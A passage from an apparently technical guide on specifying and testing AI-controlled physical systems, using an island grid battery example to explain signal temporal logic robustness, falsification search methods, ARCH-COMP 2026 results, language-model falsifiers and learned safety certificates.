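Logically equivalent wordings of a specification can also give different scores. Suppose the battery must hold more than 40 per cent when demand exceeds 80 MW, and more than 20 per cent otherwise. An engineer can write this as "demand is high and charge exceeds 40, or demand is not high and charge exceeds 20", or as "if demand is high, charge exceeds 40, and if it isn't, charge exceeds 20". With demand at 81 MW and charge at 60 per cent, the first wording gives a score of 1 and the second gives 20. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues point out this effect when they translate Simulink diagrams into STL. They also tried a version of robustness that adds scores together where the standard one takes the minimum, and found that the better choice depended on both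 the model and the specification.

### Rules that one trace cannot settle

If the recovery rule had no deadline, a day without recovery would not refute it, because the battery might still recover tomorrow. A single bad moment refutes an "always" rule with no end time, but no finite trace can confirm it. Adding a time limit lets one long enough trace settle either kind of rule.

Checking a bound on a probability takes many traces. Dalrymple's limit of one harmful run in ten thousand also requires a comparison, because it counts only harm to people who would have been unharmed if the AI controller had done nothing. Suppose three generators fail together and the frequency drops to 49.2 Hz. To find out whether the policy made things worse, the engineer has to repeat the run with the same demand and failures but the battery idle. If the frequency then drops to 48.5 Hz, the policy helped. Properties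 of several traces taken together are called hyperproperties, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect safety specifications to include them, along with counterfactual questions and statements about probability. They note that reward functions, the usual way to state goals in machine learning, typically can't express any of these.

A simulator suits such comparisons because nobody can replay an evening on a real grid. But if the islanders react to what the battery does, the two runs diverge, and the modeller has to decide which chance events would have been the same in both.

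Ordinary STL also cannot express some rules that could be checked on a single trace, such as a limit of 60 seconds a day on the total time that the frequency spends outside a narrower band. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that counts the time steps on which a condition holds and compares the total with a threshold, and it defines a robustness score for that operator.

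### Specification levels 0 to 7

The GS AI paper ranks specifications, like world models and verifiers, by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | Specification | What that could mean for the battery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The search has nothing to look for |
| 1 | A pool of human judges assesses safety | Grid engineers read a few hundred traces |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets | A language model grades each trace against "keep the grid stable" |
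| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The limits on frequency and charge |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | "No failure causes serious disruption", with a trained network to recognise disruption |
| 5 | A formal specification that AI assembles from parts, all of which people audit | AI drafts fifty rules and engineers check each one |
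| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full account of safe operation, including hospitals and repair crews |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | It would also cover whether the island should have the battery at all |

A tester would rank the levels a little differently. Human judges at level 1 can recognise a danger that nobody wrote down, but they are far too slow to judge a million traces. An AI judge at level 2 is faster but makes its own mistakes. From level 3 upwards, a program can usually compute the verdict, and at levels 3, 5 and 6 anyone can check the computation. Level 4 ranks above level 3 in the paper, but its counterexamples may be less reliable because a search for low scores may find traces that the neural network misjudges rather than traces on which the policy fails.

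Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing safety specifications as routine in automated controller design, which includes the battery example. Specifications are harder to write for systems with a broader scope. To require that a chatbot never give harmful advice, an engineer would need a very detailed world model, because the effect of advice depends on many facts about the person who follows it. She could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then she would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about what counts as harm in some cases.

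Engineers often use a proxy instead, which is easier to measure and normally accompanies harm. The frequency limit is a proxy, since the islanders care about whether their lights stay on. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target, so a policy trained to satisfy the proxy may do so in ways that still cause harm. A search for violations also pushes towards extreme cases, where the proxy is less likely to match the harm, so some of the counterexamples will show a fault in the rule.

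### Rules that forbid the harmless or permit the harmful

The island's recovery rule has both kinds of fault. Suppose the battery holds 20 MWh and a generator fails when the charge is at 19 per cent, or 3.8 MWh. That is more than the 2.5 MWh needed until the standby plant takes over, so the frequency stays in the band. The battery has worked as intended, but its charge never rises above the initial 19 per cent in the first 300 seconds, so the rule gives a score of −1. An engineer who looks at this counterexample will notice that the 300-second deadline falls before the standby plant takes over, so the policy could meet it only by recharging while the grid still needs the battery's power. She can extend the deadline to, say, 45 minutes.

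The other fault never shows up as a counterexample. If a generator fails when the charge is at 60 per cent, the charge is above 20 per cent at that moment, which satisfies "eventually". The policy can then sell all its energy and leave the battery empty for the rest of the evening, and the rule still gives a score of 40. The engineer can repair this by requiring the charge to be above 20 per cent throughout the hour after the deadline. To discover the fault, she has to check whether the rule rejects a trace she knows is bad.

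Both kinds of fault appear in work on self-driving cars. In *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020) leave the other cars in their highway simulations as free as possible, and note that the worst cases are then not always meaningful. If another driver swerves into the tested car, a plain "no collisions" rule counts the crash as a failure of the policy. They therefore use rules that constrain only the tested car. For example, when its distance from another car becomes unsafe, it may accelerate only up to a limit during its reaction time and must then brake at or above a minimum rate.

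The plain collision rule used for comparison joins its conditions on the distances to the two other cars with "and". Read literally, the rule is broken only when the tested car gets too close to both cars at once. This may be a misprint, but a search that used the formula as printed would miss most collisions.

A proof cannot catch such mistakes, because it takes the specification as given. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues note that a specification cannot itself be proven correct, and that a bug in it invalidates the assurance the proof provides. They introduced IronSpec, a set of methods for testing specifications, and applied it to six real systems that already had proofs. They found ten bugs in the specifications.

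### Testing specifications written by language models

Language models now write specifications too, and Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, has worked with colleagues on testing these specifications. They are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Each has a *precondition*, which states what inputs a program must handle, and a *postcondition*, which states what outputs are acceptable. Sergey and his colleagues test the specifications with property-based testing, in which a tool generates random inputs and checks a stated property on each.

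*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) presents LeetProof, a system built around this method. A language model reads the description of a programming task, drafts a specification and writes about ten test cases, each with an input and the intended output. Lean checks the draft for type errors, and a language model reviews it. LeetProof then tests whether the precondition allows each input and the postcondition accepts each intended output. Finally, it looks for a wrong output that the postcondition also accepts, trying random outputs first and then small changes to the intended one, such as flipping true to false or inserting an element into a list.

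In one example, the program must decide whether an array was sorted and then rotated. The draft postcondition required only that if the answer is "true", the array has this property. A program that always answers "false" would satisfy it, for the same reason that a day without failures satisfies the recovery rule. The tool exposed this fault by changing the intended answer from "true" to "false" and showing that the postcondition still accepted it.

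They evaluated the system on 188 of the 189 tasks in *Verina* (2025), a benchmark with human-checked reference specifications. For 150 tasks, the generated specification was logically equivalent to the reference. For another 33, they attributed the difference to an error in the reference, a harmless variation or an ambiguous description. (The paper gives the total for these two groups as 169, but its counts add up to 183.) The remaining five specifications were faulty, all of them too strict. The reviewing model had passed seven faulty specifications, and random testing caught only two of them. In three of the five it missed, the test cases happened to satisfy the extra restrictions, so testing could not reveal the faults.

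The method did better on specifications that people had written. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026), by Sergey and Yueyang Feng, reports applying it to the reference specifications of *Verina* and a similar benchmark, CLEVER. It found problems in 13 of 188 *Verina* tasks and 18 of 104 CLEVER tasks, about a tenth of the tasks tested. One of the 18 was a bug in the reference program rather than in the specification. Testing took 9 minutes to find the *Verina* problems. Using an AI theorem prover to compare the generated specifications with the references took about 8 hours and raised the number of *Verina* problems found from 13 to 16.

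One of the faulty specifications was for a program that returns the last position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent. The postcondition put no lower limit on the answer, so it accepted −2 as well. It also accepted 0 for an empty list when the number sought was 0, because Lean returns 0 by default when a program reads past the end of a list of integers. A verifier would have certified a program that gave these wrong answers.

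These results apply only partly to safety specifications. The search for wrong outputs assumes that each input has exactly one right output, but the battery can respond safely to a failure in countless ways. Sergey acknowledges this limitation and suggests looser checks, such as requiring any two accepted outputs to be equivalent under a definition the user supplies. For the battery, an engineer could take a good trace and alter it in ways she knows are dangerous, such as emptying the battery an hour after a failure. The recovery rule would accept the altered trace, which would show her the loophole. She would still miss any loophole that involves a danger she hasn't thought of.

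## Searching for violations

Once every run has a score, looking for a counterexample becomes a minimisation problem. Let $x_0$ be the state in which a run starts, and let $u$ be the input signal, meaning everything that acts on the system from outside during the run, such as demand and generator failures. From these two the simulator computes a trace $M(x_0, u)$. For a specification $\varphi$, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues state the problem as

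$$\min_{x_0,\ u}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\ M(x_0,u),\ 0\big)$$

where $x_0$ and $u$ range over the starting states and input signals that the tester admits. The search can stop at the first pair with a negative score. Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a system satisfies its specification, so testers can't expect to find the exact minimum either. Peltomäki and Porres (2023), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, call the method sound but not complete. Any counterexample it returns is a real violation in the simulator, but it can miss faults.

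Demand on the island varies randomly, and the policy may also choose its actions at random, but the formula assumes that the same inputs always give the same trace. The tester therefore fixes the seed of the random-number generator or treats it as another input.

### A search with four parameters

Suppose the island's engineer has a new policy that keeps 4.5 MWh in reserve from 18:00 to 22:00. The battery reacts to a loss of generation after 0.2 seconds, and standby plant takes over after 15 minutes, as before. Once all the lost power has been replaced, the policy recharges the battery at 5 MW until the reserve is full again.

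The engineer begins by *parameterising* the disturbances. An input signal has a value at every moment, which is far too much for a search program to vary, so she describes it with a few numbers. She holds demand fixed and lets two generators each lose some or all of their 10 MW. That leaves four parameters, the time and size of each loss. (For a car, testers usually set the throttle and brake at a few evenly spaced control points and let the simulator fill in the rest.)

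The program then picks values for the four parameters, simulates the evening and scores the trace. The first two runs below use random values, and each later run changes one value from the previous run. The simulator ends a run if the frequency drops to 49 Hz.

| Run | First loss | Second loss | Frequency score (Hz) | Lowest charge (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18:40, 6 MW | 21:10, 9 MW | 0.39 | 2.25 |
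| 2 | 19:20, 7 MW | 19:40, 8 MW | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 19:20, 7 MW | 19:30, 8 MW | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 19:20, 9.5 MW | 19:30, 8 MW | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 19:20, 9.5 MW | 19:30, 9 MW | −0.50 | 0 |

The frequency score is a poor guide here. While the battery has charge, the frequency dips only during the 0.2 seconds before the battery reacts, so the score depends only on the larger loss, unless the two losses almost coincide. It ranks run 1 as more dangerous than run 2, although run 2 drains the battery much further. The engineer therefore has the program minimise the lowest charge and uses the frequency only to decide whether a run counts as a violation.

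In run 5, the battery runs out at 19:44:10, which is 50 seconds before standby plant can replace the second loss. The frequency leaves the band within a second, and the search stops.

Next comes *shrinking*, which means simplifying the counterexample for as long as it still fails. If the engineer removes either loss, the policy passes, so both are necessary. With losses of 9.1 and 9 MW it still fails, but with 9 and 9 it survives. If she keeps the original sizes and moves the losses apart, it fails until they are 16.5 minutes apart. These trials point to a general condition. Each megawatt lost costs the battery 0.25 MWh, and each minute of recharging returns a twelfth of a megawatt-hour. For losses of $s_1$ and $s_2$ megawatts that are $d$ minutes apart, the policy fails when

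$$s_1 + s_2 > 18 + \max\left(0,\ \frac{d-15}{3}\right).$$

It therefore fails whenever two complete generator failures occur less than 21 minutes apart. Knowing this is more useful than knowing that it failed at 19:44 on one simulated evening.

Finally, someone has to replay the counterexample, ideally with separate software. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify models of machines under software control, does this for every entry it can. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong this year. One tool, FalCAuN, checks signals only at separate points in time, and some of the violations it found disappeared when the checker also considered the signals between those points. In another case, a throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The inputs stayed just below that limit, but the results file rounded them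 to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected them.

### How the methods choose the next run

**Random sampling** needs only a range for each parameter. It can't get stuck, but it doesn't use the results of earlier runs. About 0.27 per cent of all combinations of the four parameters defeat the island's policy, so random sampling needs about 370 runs on average to find one. At a thousand runs a second, that takes less than half a second, so a more sophisticated method isn't worth the effort. If the simulator ran in real time, the same runs would take more than two months. Random sampling also becomes impractical when many parameters have to be right at once. If a violation requires ten control points to lie in the top fifth of their ranges, random sampling finds it about once in ten million runs.

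**Simulated annealing** makes a random change to the current run and keeps it if the score falls. It sometimes keeps a change that raises the score, which helps it escape local minima, but becomes less likely to do so as the search goes on. **Evolutionary search** works with a group of runs, discarding those with high scores and varying or combining the rest to produce new ones. CMA-ES, a widely used version, draws each group from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and stretches the distribution towards the best members.

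Both methods need a score that changes when the parameters change. Suppose the search on the island is testing two complete failures three hours apart. The battery recharges fully in between, so the lowest charge is 2 MWh, and small changes to either time don't affect it. The search has to jump to a gap of less than 45 minutes before the score begins to fall. Engineers can help by writing a better score. The competition tool ATheNA uses a weighted average of the robustness and a hand-written score, much as the island's engineer used the charge. Its developers wrote a separate score for each requirement by reverse-engineering the model. A developer facing an unfamiliar system may not have this kind of help.

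**Bayesian optimisation** uses more computation to choose each run. It fits a statistical model to all the scores so far, which predicts a score for every untried input and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It then picks an input with a low predicted score, a high uncertainty, or both. The extra computation is worthwhile when one simulation takes minutes or hours. The usual statistical models assume that nearby inputs have similar scores, and they work poorly with many parameters. The island's frequency score violates that assumption, since it jumps from 0.38 to −0.50 when the second loss grows from 8 to 9 MW. The variant Part-X divides the input space into regions and fits a separate model in each, so the score needs to be continuous only locally.

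Other tools learn an approximation of the simulator that takes less compute to run, and search that instead. ARIsTEO tests each failure it finds in the approximation on the original model and, if the failure is spurious, uses the result to improve the approximation. Peltomäki and Porres train two neural networks, one to predict the score of an input and one to turn random noise into inputs that the first predicts will fail. They acknowledge that the training can get stuck in local minima.

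**Adaptive stress testing** looks for likely failures, as the plausibility weights described earlier do. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Here the learning program plays the opponent and chooses the disturbances at each time step. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the most likely failure as the solution of

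$$\max_{u}\ p(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho\big(\varphi, M(x_0,u), 0\big) < 0,$$

where $p(u)$ is the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, according to a model that comes from experts or data. If the steps are independent, the logarithm of $p(u)$ is a sum with one term per step, so each term can serve as the reward for its step. A run that ends safely receives a penalty, which is larger the further the run stayed from failure.

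At the failure rate assumed earlier, the probability that a given generator fails in a given second is about one in 3.6 million, and its natural logarithm is about −15. A violation that needs two failures therefore scores about −30, and one that needs three scores about −45, so the program learns to prefer the first. The penalty for a safe run has to be set with care, because if it is below 30, the program scores highest by causing no failures all evening. The program may also keep repeating the first kind of failure it learned to cause.

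**Gradients** are available if the engineer writes the simulator so that a computer can differentiate it. The program then calculates how the score responds to each parameter instead of trying out changes. In run 2, the gradient shows that an extra megawatt in either loss would lower the charge by 0.25 MWh, and that bringing the losses a minute closer would lower it by 0.08 MWh. One step can improve all the parameters together, which is a great advantage when there are thousands. But robustness takes the minimum over all moments, so the gradient reflects only the worst one. For the frequency score in run 2, the gradient is zero for every parameter except the size of the larger loss. Corso and colleagues mention smooth approximations of robustness, which let other moments contribute. Smoothing doesn't help with a true plateau, where the gradient is zero because the score doesn't change with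 the parameters.

**Black-box checking** borrows model checking from verification to search for violations. In the method Waga (2020) describes in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, the tool first learns an automaton, a model with a finite number of states, from simulation results. A model checker then examines every behaviour of the automaton, and the tool replays any violation in the simulator. If the violation reappears, it is a counterexample. Otherwise, it shows where the automaton is wrong, so the tool corrects the automaton and tries again. If the model checker finds no violation, the tool looks for inputs on which the automaton and the simulator disagree. When it can't find any, it reports that the specification is satisfied, which Waga notes "is not always correct".

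Testers can reuse the automaton for other specifications of the same system. However, the tool has to restrict each input to a few values. In this year's competition, FalCAuN allowed three throttle positions and two brake settings for one of the cars. If the island's engineer allowed only losses of 0, 5 and 10 MW, the tool would find the fault in her policy, but it would miss a fault that appears only at 7 MW.

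### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP's falsification category gives the most recent comparison of such tools. Its models include an automatic gearbox, a fuel controller, a magnet that a neural network keeps in position, five cars driving in a row, a pacemaker and a steam condenser. Eight tools took part, though few attempted every requirement. Each tool was to try to violate each requirement ten times, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers added uniform random sampling as a baseline.

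The results below are for the version of the contest that fixes the input format. The first number is how many of the ten attempts found a violation, and the number in brackets is the mean number of simulations in the successful attempts.

| Requirement | Random sampling | ATheNA (simulated annealing) | Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian optimisation) | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | GLLMPro (language model) |
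|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| After changing into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 10 (48) | 10 (119) | 10 (37) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car stays below a speed of 50 for the first 8 | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
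| A rule about the gaps between the five cars | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 10 (32) | 10 (4.5) | 7 (251) |
| The pacemaker delivers 8 to 15 beats in 10 seconds | 6 (576) | 10 (130) | 10 (201) | No result | 10 (4.8) |

Random sampling did surprisingly well. It found violations of 15 of the 29 requirements in this version in all ten attempts, and on some of them it beat far more complex tools, so many of these benchmarks are evidently not very hard. But it never found violations of eight others, including the speed limit in the first row, which the car can break only by keeping its throttle almost fully open and its brake almost untouched for most of the 20 seconds.

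CRLFal looks strongest in this table, with a budget of only 100 simulations. Its reward measures how much each moment contributes to a violation and ignores probability, so this result is not evidence for adaptive stress testing itself. Its developers also reported no results for several of the models. Ψ-TaLiRo had to split its 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements, and its figures are carried over from 2025. The means leave out failed attempts, which makes a tool that succeeds only in the easy cases look better than it is. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner and advise engineers to choose the tool that suits their needs.

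In 2026, no tool found a violation of the requirement for the steam condenser, whose controller is a neural network. But according to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, a tool called FReaK, which didn't enter that year, found one in all ten attempts in 2025, after 45 simulations on average. An engineer who relied on the 2026 tools would have seen thousands of safe runs and missed the violation.

An older comparison on AI-controlled systems, *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021), reached a similar result with four search algorithms. Each failed on some benchmark that another could falsify. So it makes sense to run several methods, especially since they can share a simulator and scoring program.

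### Language models as falsifiers

GLLMPro is one of two recent tools in which a language model chooses the next run. It prompts OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate up to eight new inputs at a time, based on the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of earlier runs. A separate program discards malformed or repeated inputs.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built the other, LLM-Falsifier, which prompts the model for one input at a time. The prompt contains the last ten runs, with some output values from each and the moment that determined its score. They tested it with the smaller model GPT-5 mini on 21 requirements from the version of the 2025 competition that leaves the input format open. They ranked the tools by success rate and then by mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first or tied for first on 14 requirements, although it was limited to 100 simulations per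 attempt and the other tools to 1,500. On six requirements, every attempt found a counterexample in the first simulation.

A numerical method can do that only by luck, because it has no information before its first run. The language model can use the names. For the speed limit, it only has to work out that a car goes fastest with full throttle and no brake. The researchers checked this by removing information from the prompt. Given only numbered inputs and scores, the still smaller GPT-5 nano needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit, and failed in one attempt out of ten. When the prompt also included the names and the requirement, it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. These benchmarks have been public for years, so the models may also have seen some of the answers in training, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

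The method does much worse where common sense doesn't help. On one requirement for the magnet, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten after 39 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier never violated two of the rules about gear changes. Gears are whole numbers, so the score takes only a few fixed values and the model can't use it to guide the search. GLLMPro's results are just as uneven. It needed one simulation to break the speed limit, but it broke the rule about gaps in only seven attempts out of ten, while random sampling broke that rule every time.

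On the gearbox model, LLM-Falsifier took 82 seconds per step with GPT-5 mini. In that time, the island's simulator could complete 82,000 random runs, of which about 220 would be counterexamples. A language model is worth using when each simulation is slow and the inputs have meaningful names. It could also supply the first few runs for a numerical method, as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest.

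### From one violation to many

All these comparisons count a search as finished when it finds its first violation. A developer needs to find more than that, because a policy can fail in several unrelated ways. But if the search continues, it tends to return small variations of the first failure, such as losses at 19:21 and 19:30 instead of 19:20 and 19:30. The developer learns nothing new from these variations.

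The simplest remedy is to restart the search many times from random points. The engineer can also add a term to the score that rewards distance from the counterexamples already found. Or, once she understands a kind of failure, she can exclude it from the search. On the island, she could search only cases where the two losses are at least 21 minutes apart. Any failure she then finds must have a different cause.

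The engineer then needs to sort the results. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest grouping violations by which part of the specification they break, so that a developer can, for instance, pick out the failures in which a car came too close to the one in front. But this grouping may not separate causes finely enough. An empty battery and a slow reaction both break the island's frequency limit, and the engineer would have to check the battery's charge to tell them apart.

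A milder but more likely failure is often more important than the most extreme one. The island's battery empties soonest if both generators fail completely at the same moment, so a search for the worst outcome will tend towards that case. But if two generators fail at random times during the evening, the chance that they fail within a second of each other is about one in 7,000, while the chance that they fail less than 21 minutes apart is one in six. Under the random process assumed earlier, two failures less than 21 minutes apart happen about once in 23 years, which gives the engineer some idea of how urgent the repair is, though the earlier caveat about storms applies.

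### Repairs that fit only the known failures

Developers can use counterexamples to correct a policy by hand or to train it further. Either way, the policy may handle those examples correctly but keep the underlying fault. Suppose the search on the island returned fifty counterexamples, all between 19:00 and 20:00 because it started from a case in that hour and made only small changes. The engineer retrains the policy on them, and it then keeps 5 MWh in reserve during that hour and 4.5 MWh for the rest of the evening. A reserve of 5 MWh is enough for two complete failures, so the new policy passes all fifty cases. But about three quarters of the failing combinations remain, and a fresh random search would find one after about 490 runs.

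The engineer could have noticed this by holding back some of the failures from retraining, as machine-learning researchers hold back data to test a model. The held-back cases must come from an independent search, since the retrained policy would also pass another ten from the same hour. If ten failures were spread evenly over the evening, the chance that it passed them all would be about one in a million. She should also run the whole search again on the new policy, because a repair can introduce faults that the old policy didn't have. The old counterexamples are still worth keeping as a quick check on later versions, but passing them is weak evidence that a policy is safe in other cases.

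Suppose she now raises the reserve to 5 MWh for the whole evening. As with the larger reserve in the earlier example, it then takes a third failure to defeat the policy, so a search whose four parameters describe only two failures will never find a violation.

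## What a failed proof attempt yields

No number of safe runs completes a search, but a verifier can finish by proving that no pair of failures defeats the new policy. The verifier might also return a counterexample, or run out of time or memory without an answer.

### Proof, counterexample or no answer

After a proof, the engineer can stop simulating the cases it covers and simulate the ones it left out, such as a third failure. If the verifier returns a counterexample, she has to replay and shrink it, just as she would one from a search.

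Running out of time is the easiest outcome to misread, because a system can be safe and still be too hard for a particular verifier. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) ran an older tool, FOSSIL, ten times on a system of linear equations with eight state variables. The attempts differed only in the random numbers FOSSIL started from. Eight produced a proof and two didn't.

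*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. A method that Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina published in 2025 ran out of memory on a random system with three state variables, but Kong's group proved in 11 minutes that the same system reaches its goal safely with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

What an unfinished proof attempt reveals depends on the tool. Some tools report only "unknown". Others divide the starting conditions into cells and try to prove each one safe, which leaves a list of unproven cells when the attempt ends. Any violation in the model must start in one of those cells, so the search can be limited to them, though they may contain no violation.

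### Refining a coarse model

A verifier can also fail because its model is too coarse. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that a reserve of 6 MWh survives any two losses of up to 10 MW each, whatever their timing. Each loss takes at most 2.5 MWh from the battery. Her first model ignores the times and records only whether the charge is 0–2, 2–4 or 4–6 MWh. It is an over-approximation because it allows any charge within a band and allows recharging between losses.

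The verifier returns a counterexample in which the first loss takes the charge from the top band to the bottom band and the second empties the battery. The counterexample is spurious, because in the detailed model the charge falls from 6 MWh to 3.5 MWh and then to 1 MWh. It arose because the coarse model allowed the battery to start with only 4 MWh.

The engineer gives charges from 5.5 to 6 MWh their own band and tries again. Now the first loss leaves at least 3 MWh, but the model may place this charge only in the band from 2 to 4 MWh, and a second loss could empty a battery that holds 2 MWh. This counterexample is spurious too, so she splits that band at 3 MWh. The second loss then always leaves at least 0.5 MWh, and the proof succeeds for every time and size of the two losses.

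Computer scientists call this loop counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It adds detail only where a spurious counterexample requires it. The engineer ended up with five bands, whereas steps of 0.5 MWh across the whole range would have required twelve.

With the old reserve of 4.5 MWh, the loop ends with a real violation. The coarse counterexample again consists of two losses without times, so the engineer has to find times at which they empty the battery. Two complete failures ten minutes apart empty it, but two failures three hours apart don't. If she tried only the three-hour gap, she would wrongly dismiss the counterexample as spurious.

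A reserve of exactly 5 MWh is just enough to survive two complete failures. Any band around 5 MWh, however narrow, also contains slightly lower charges from which the battery would run out. The loop could therefore keep splitting bands until it exhausted its budget, even though the policy is safe in the model. Kong and colleagues prove, in a related result, that a fine enough division of the state space will confirm a valid certificate if the certificate meets its conditions with some margin. Here the failure to find a proof indicates that the policy has no margin, which the engineer would want to know because no real battery holds exactly 5 MWh.

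Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a variant that makes the specification stricter. If the charge in the coarse model differs from that in the detailed one by at most 0.5 MWh, the verifier has to show that the coarse model's charge never drops below 0.5 MWh. If it can't, the engineer builds a closer approximation and tries again. Abate warns that such methods scale badly because they either build small models slowly or large ones quickly. Dividing each of the island's twelve quantities (its frequency, its charge and the output of its ten generators) into ten bands would give a trillion combinations.

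### Learning a certificate from its failures

A certificate can make it unnecessary to list these combinations. In the methods Abate describes, it is a function that gives each state a number, and a few conditions on the function imply the property to be proved. A *Lyapunov function* shows that a system settles to a resting point. It is lowest at that point and decreases along every nearby path. A *barrier function* shows that a system never enters an unsafe state. A *supermartingale* is the counterpart for random systems, and its value has to decrease only on average.

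Kranzlmüller and colleagues give three conditions for a barrier function $B$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state } x\\
B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every starting state } x\\
\tfrac{dB}{dt} &< 0 && \text{whenever } B(x) = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Every run starts with $B$ at zero or below. To reach an unsafe state, a run would have to take $B$ up through zero, but under the last condition $B$ is always falling when it equals zero.

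Suppose one generator fails completely and the battery holds 3 MWh. Let $r$ be the number of minutes until standby plant takes over and $c$ the charge in MWh. Each minute, $r$ falls by 1 and $c$ by one sixth. A state is unsafe if $c = 0$. One program, the learner, proposes functions of the form $ar + b - c$, and another, the checker, looks for a state where a condition fails.

| Candidate | Value at the start ($r=15$, $c=3$) | Lowest value with an empty battery | Change per minute | Answer from the checker |
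|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1r + 0.5 - c$ | −1 | 0.5 | +0.067 | Fails at $r=6$, $c=1.1$ |
| $0.2r + 0.5 - c$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.033 | Fails at $r=15$, $c=3$ |
| $0.18r + 0.1 - c$ | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.013 | All conditions hold |

The first candidate is zero and rising at the returned state, so the learner makes the function steeper. The second candidate is then positive at the start, so the learner lowers it, and the third candidate passes.

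Neither returned state is dangerous. In one, six minutes remain and the battery holds 1.1 MWh, more than the 1 MWh required. The other is the normal start of an outage. The policy was safe, and both states reveal faults in the candidate functions.

Some states at which a candidate fails would lead to unsafe behaviour. The first candidate also fails at $r=10$ and $c=1.5$, and a battery in that state would run out. But a battery that starts with 3 MWh still has almost 2.2 MWh at $r=10$, so the policy never reaches this state. A tester who receives a state from the checker should simulate the policy from it. If the run becomes unsafe, she still has to find out whether the policy can reach that state from a permitted start.

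The loop may also run forever when the policy is unsafe. With a starting charge of 2 MWh, the battery runs out before standby plant takes over, so no function can meet all the conditions, and the checker would reject every candidate the learner proposed. An ordinary simulation from that starting charge would find the violation in one run, so it makes sense to search by simulation alongside the loop.

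*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a random system in which, again, the certificate fails but the policy still works. A robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01 but slips back by the same distance a quarter of the time, so it gains 0.005 per step on average. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target, which must shrink by at least 0.005 per step on average. If a slope raises the chance of slipping to 35 per cent at its steepest point, the average gain there falls to 0.003. The certificate is then no longer valid, but the robot still moves closer to the target on average everywhere and will reach it.

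### Neural networks as certificates

For more complex systems, the learner is usually a neural network. The network trains on a finite sample of states, and a solver searches the whole state space for a state where a condition fails. The network then trains again with that state added to its data. Abate calls this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, and FOSSIL, which Abate and others released in 2021, works this way. Kong and colleagues point out that some solvers work only to a set tolerance, so they may return a state where the conditions hold, which adds rounds to the loop.

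Training a policy may already have produced a good candidate certificate. In reinforcement learning, a *value function* gives the total reward a policy is expected to earn from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, under suitable rewards and some further conditions, if a policy meets its specification with probability 1, subtracting its value function from a constant gives a supermartingale. They confirmed this on small grid worlds, where they could calculate the value function exactly. If the value function is learned from samples, a failed check might reflect only an error in the estimate.

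Recent results show what kinds of system these methods can handle:

| Source | Systems | State variables | Time to a valid certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* | Small machines, such as a robot arm, with a fixed neural controller | 2 to 6 | 2 to 33 minutes |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | Equations without randomness | 2 to 9 | 0.5 to 19 seconds |
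| Kong and colleagues | Random systems with a fixed controller | 2 to 5 | 14 seconds to 32 hours |

Kranzlmüller and colleagues get their short times partly by merging the learner and the checker. During training, they calculate bounds on the network's output over whole sets of states, so the certificate is proven once the training error reaches zero. On the system with eight variables, their method took 1.0 second on average, while FOSSIL took 48 seconds and about 17 rounds. But FOSSIL needed only one round and 1.6 seconds for a system with nine variables, and it was far faster than the new method on one with two variables. The number of variables is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty.

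Kong and colleagues tested their method on one family of random systems with different numbers of variables. It took 14 seconds with two variables, 11 minutes with three, 71 minutes with four and 32 hours with five. The number of cells grew from 607 to about 342,000.

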